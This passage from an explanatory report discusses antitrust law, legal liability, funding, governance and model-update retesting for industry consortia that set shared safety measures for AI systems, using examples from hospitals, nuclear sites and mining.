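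The Justice Department and the FTC asked for ideas on new guidance in February 2026, with a deadline of 24 April. They were still working on it in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), and do not appear to have issued a replacement by early December. On 3 December the Justice Department published a memo on companies' use of AI, but it covers how they should comply with existing law. *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the memo calls for rigorous internal controls.

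Groups can still use an older U.S. law, the *National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993*, which covers joint research and testing, including collecting and analysing research information. Courts must judge such work by its actual effect on competition and can't treat it as automatically illegal. A group can also limit the damages it might have to pay by notifying the antitrust agencies. Once the government has published a notice, a company that wins an antitrust case over the joint work can recover only its actual losses, plus interest and legal costs, instead of the usual three times its losses.

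Joint ventures that seek antitrust protection under the US National Cooperative Research and Production Act (NCRPA) take on paperwork and lose some privacy. The Justice Department's *Filing a Notification Under the NCRPA* explains that the public notice names the venture's members, and that the group must report any change of membership within 90 days. The Act also doesn't protect exchanges of price or cost information unless the work reasonably requires them.

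Standards bodies can get similar protection, but only if their procedures include openness, a balance of interests and a right of appeal. A consortium in which users can always outvote suppliers might fail that test, though it could still qualify as a research venture. Even in a qualifying standards body, the limit on damages doesn't cover members who take part in an illegal decision and whose business is likely to benefit directly.

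The debate in Washington in 2026 was mostly about a different kind of agreement, one to slow down AI development. AI developers asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption so that they could coordinate a slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. A lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of having already made such an agreement illegally (Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). Hospitals that count false alarms are much less likely to restrict competition, but such headlines may make their lawyers more cautious.

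The free-market think tank CEI wants to reduce the uncertainty with a safe harbour for AI safety work that would also cover problems such as model drift. Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) oppose a formal exemption for developers, and one warns that industries have a long history of "setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications". Several of the experts would welcome guidance or a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells a group whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. A user group with a specific plan could request a letter now, but it wouldn't stop a supplier from suing.

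### Five hospitals and one fact sheet

Suppose five competing private hospitals want to buy an AI system that warns nurses about sepsis. One supplier refuses to complete a fact sheet, and the hospitals agree that none of them will buy its product until it does.

The five hospitals have a reasonable defence. Every supplier faces the same condition and can meet it by answering questions. The answers let hospitals compare products, which should make suppliers compete harder on accuracy. But each hospital has given up its freedom to decide for itself, and a supplier may be unable to answer because it built its product on another company's model. If that supplier depends on these five customers, the agreement could put it out of business.

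Arguing that patients would be safer may not be enough. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected a similar argument from the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had banned competitive bidding because it said cheap engineering would endanger the public. A U.S. Chamber of Commerce expert reads the case as arguably preventing regulators from weighing safety against harm to competition. The hospitals should therefore emphasise that fact sheets help buyers choose.

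The hospitals' combined market share matters too. According to the EU guidelines, joint buyers are unlikely to have market power if they account for no more than 15 per cent of both the market where they buy and the market where they sell. Five of the several thousand hospitals in the United States would be far below that share of buyers. But if the system were for a rare condition that only 20 hospitals treat, five would make up a quarter of its potential customers. The five might also treat most of the patients in one city, which could put them above 15 per cent of the market where they sell.

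The 1993 Act probably wouldn't help much, because it excludes agreements that restrict members' other activities more than the joint work reasonably requires. The hospitals can compare fact sheets and test results without promising to boycott anyone.

They have safer ways to get most of what they want:

- They can publish the questions and recommend that hospitals ask them, with each hospital making its own decision.
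- They can share completed fact sheets and counts of missed cases, leaving out prices and buying plans.
- They can hold a genuine joint tender that makes a fact sheet one of the conditions, after taking legal advice on their combined share.
- They can ask a regulator or public funder to require fact sheets from everyone.

If each hospital decides for itself, the supplier can sell to the least demanding one. A joint tender gives the hospitals more bargaining power but commits them to buying together.

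Competition law may not apply to publicly funded hospitals when they buy supplies. In 2006 the EU's highest court ruled that the competition rules didn't cover Spanish health bodies buying supplies for free public care, because they weren't acting as businesses. NHS hospitals could make a similar argument, though procurement law would still require them to treat bidders equally.

Similarly, if a rule requires every site to stop using a detector after it misses three blades, a temporary halt for a stated safety reason is easier to defend than a promise never to buy from the supplier again. The halt would be easier still to defend if each site formally made its own decision after seeing the shared evidence.

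### Does following a shared measure help in court?

A site that adopts a consortium's safety measure remains responsible for the risk, because only the site controls how its staff use the robot. Suppose a shared template requires ten centimetres between an arm and the glovebox wall, and a site fits a longer tool without recalculating the distance. If the arm then hits the wall, the site can't blame the template. In a British prosecution under general health and safety law, the company running the site would have to prove that it wasn't reasonably practicable to do more.

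Following a shared template can still be useful evidence that an organisation took reasonable care. In *Stokes v Guest, Keen and Nettlefold*, a 1968 case about a worker's cancer, an English judge said that an employer may follow a recognised practice unless common sense or newer knowledge shows it to be clearly bad. The UK Supreme Court took a similar approach in *Baker v Quantum Clothing* in 2011, ruling by three votes to two that a knitting company wasn't liable for a worker's hearing loss from noise at levels that an official code had treated as acceptable.

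A new consortium's template isn't yet a recognised practice, and a whole industry can be too slow to adopt safety measures. In 1932 an American appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though few owners supplied radios at the time.

The judge in *Stokes* also said that an employer with more knowledge than average may have to take more precautions. An employer that has read five reports of detectors missing half-hidden blades can hardly claim that it couldn't have foreseen a sixth such failure, so a cautious lawyer might advise against joining. But staying out is also a poor defence, because the same judgment requires employers to keep reasonably up to date. A member's best protection is to record what it did about each warning and, if it did nothing, why.

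The consortium may itself be sued. In 1996 New Jersey's highest court held the American Association of Blood Banks partly liable to a man who had caught HIV from a transfusion in 1984. The association, which set standards for its members, had not recommended an available screening test, and a jury put its share of the fault at 30 per cent. Other courts have been more reluctant to hold standard-setters liable, but a consortium that tells members what is safe needs insurance and a clear statement of where its advice applies.

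Contracts can move some of the cost, but not the legal duty. If a supplier limits its liability to the £50,000 price of a detector and a fault stops work worth £2 million, the site bears £1.95 million of the loss. Members could publish a model clause with a higher limit, but the supplier would probably charge more to accept it.

### Who pays when the grant ends?

A grant usually pays for developing a measure, but the consortium then has to find money to maintain it. ONR's second sandbox drew on a fund of up to £3.6 million for AI projects by several regulators. ONR says such work needs a dedicated funding route because it requires finance and contracting staff as well as engineers. It proposes, among other things, that the industry's heads of innovation agree on priorities and direct companies' money to them.

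Regular fees are steadier than grants, but members can leave. Two mining companies left EMESRT during the financial crisis. A consortium could ask members to give a year's notice before leaving and to build up a reserve for maintenance while the grant lasts. Otherwise, the incident database may close just as it becomes large enough to be useful.

Small firms that join a group have to give up staff time as well as pay fees, and the time is a larger share of what they have. If a group meets for one day every two weeks, a firm that sends one of its two robotics engineers gives up 5 per cent of its engineering time, while a firm that sends one of 40 gives up 0.25 per cent. Small firms could share a representative, or contribute by testing equipment, as some members of Japan's Construction RX Consortium do. They also need measures they can afford to follow, because a rule that assumes a full-time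 AI safety team will exclude them however low the fee is.

### Who controls the agenda?

A famous example of capture is the 1980 vote by the US National Fire Protection Association on whether to approve plastic conduit, the piping that protects electrical wires, in its electrical code. Manufacturers of steel conduit, the competing product, recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which failed by 394 votes to 390. The association found that the manufacturers had got round its rules without breaking them. In 1988 the Supreme Court refused to exempt one of them, Allied Tube, from antitrust liability.

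Keeping suppliers from voting would have prevented that, but a large user can also steer a group towards its own interests in less obvious ways. If one mining company supplies most of the engineers who write a requirement, the requirement may suit the radio network the company already owns. This can happen without bad faith, because people naturally solve the problems they know. A group can give each organisation one vote, as EMESRT's advisory group gives each company one representative, and require a minimum period of membership before anyone votes. It can also publish objections alongside the final text, so small users can see who disagreed and why.

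Workers are often missing from these groups, although they are the most likely to get hurt and to know about improvised fixes. Trade unions helped American aviation choose its safety measures, but none of RAICo's five members represents workers. British employers that recognise a union must consult its safety representatives in good time about the health and safety effects of new technology. If a consortium has already fixed the requirements, that consultation may come too late to change much. It would be more useful to invite safety representatives when the group first lists hazards, and members should pay for their time.

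Patients, cyclists and people who live near a nuclear site have even less influence, and some of them bear risks without using the system. The Coalition for Health AI includes patient advocates, and the GovAI Coalition publishes its fact sheets. A consortium could also invite public comments on a draft and list the ones it rejected. Nuclear sites would have to withhold some details for security, but they could explain which risks a robot reduces and who would bear any new ones.

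### When the supplier changes the model

Shared measures for AI also go out of date quickly. Suppose a supplier updates its vision software every three months, and a consortium needs eight months to test a version and agree on how to use it safely. By the time members publish their advice, the supplier has released two more versions.

Pooling makes testing cheaper. If a full test costs £40,000, five sites that each test four updates a year would spend £800,000 in total. If they shared one full test per update and each site ran its own £10,000 check, they would spend £360,000. Accepting only one update a year would cut this to £90,000, but members might wait months for a security fix. They could ask the supplier to issue security fixes separately from changes to the model, so that engineers have less to retest.

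Members also have to decide which changes need a full test. ONR suggests checking whether a change affects the system's inputs, the quality of its data, the model's behaviour or any safety function that depends on it. Adelard takes the stricter view that almost any retraining requires complete revalidation. For a detector that protects people's hands, the stricter view is safer until members have evidence that smaller tests catch the same faults.

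A safety measure can become unsuitable when the use changes, even if the software stays the same. ONR notes that lessons from one use may carry over less well to another that relies more heavily on AI. For example, advice written for a system that recommends where to cut would not be enough for one that makes the cuts itself.

Each shared measure should therefore name the software version, task and conditions it covers, its expiry date and the person responsible for renewing it. When a measure expires, sites need a fallback. They could use an earlier version of the model, if the supplier has agreed to keep it available, or do the work without AI. But participants in ONR's sandbox warned that relying on AI could erode people's skills, so a site that plans to return to manually steered arms has to keep enough staff in practice and include that cost when it decides whether to use AI.
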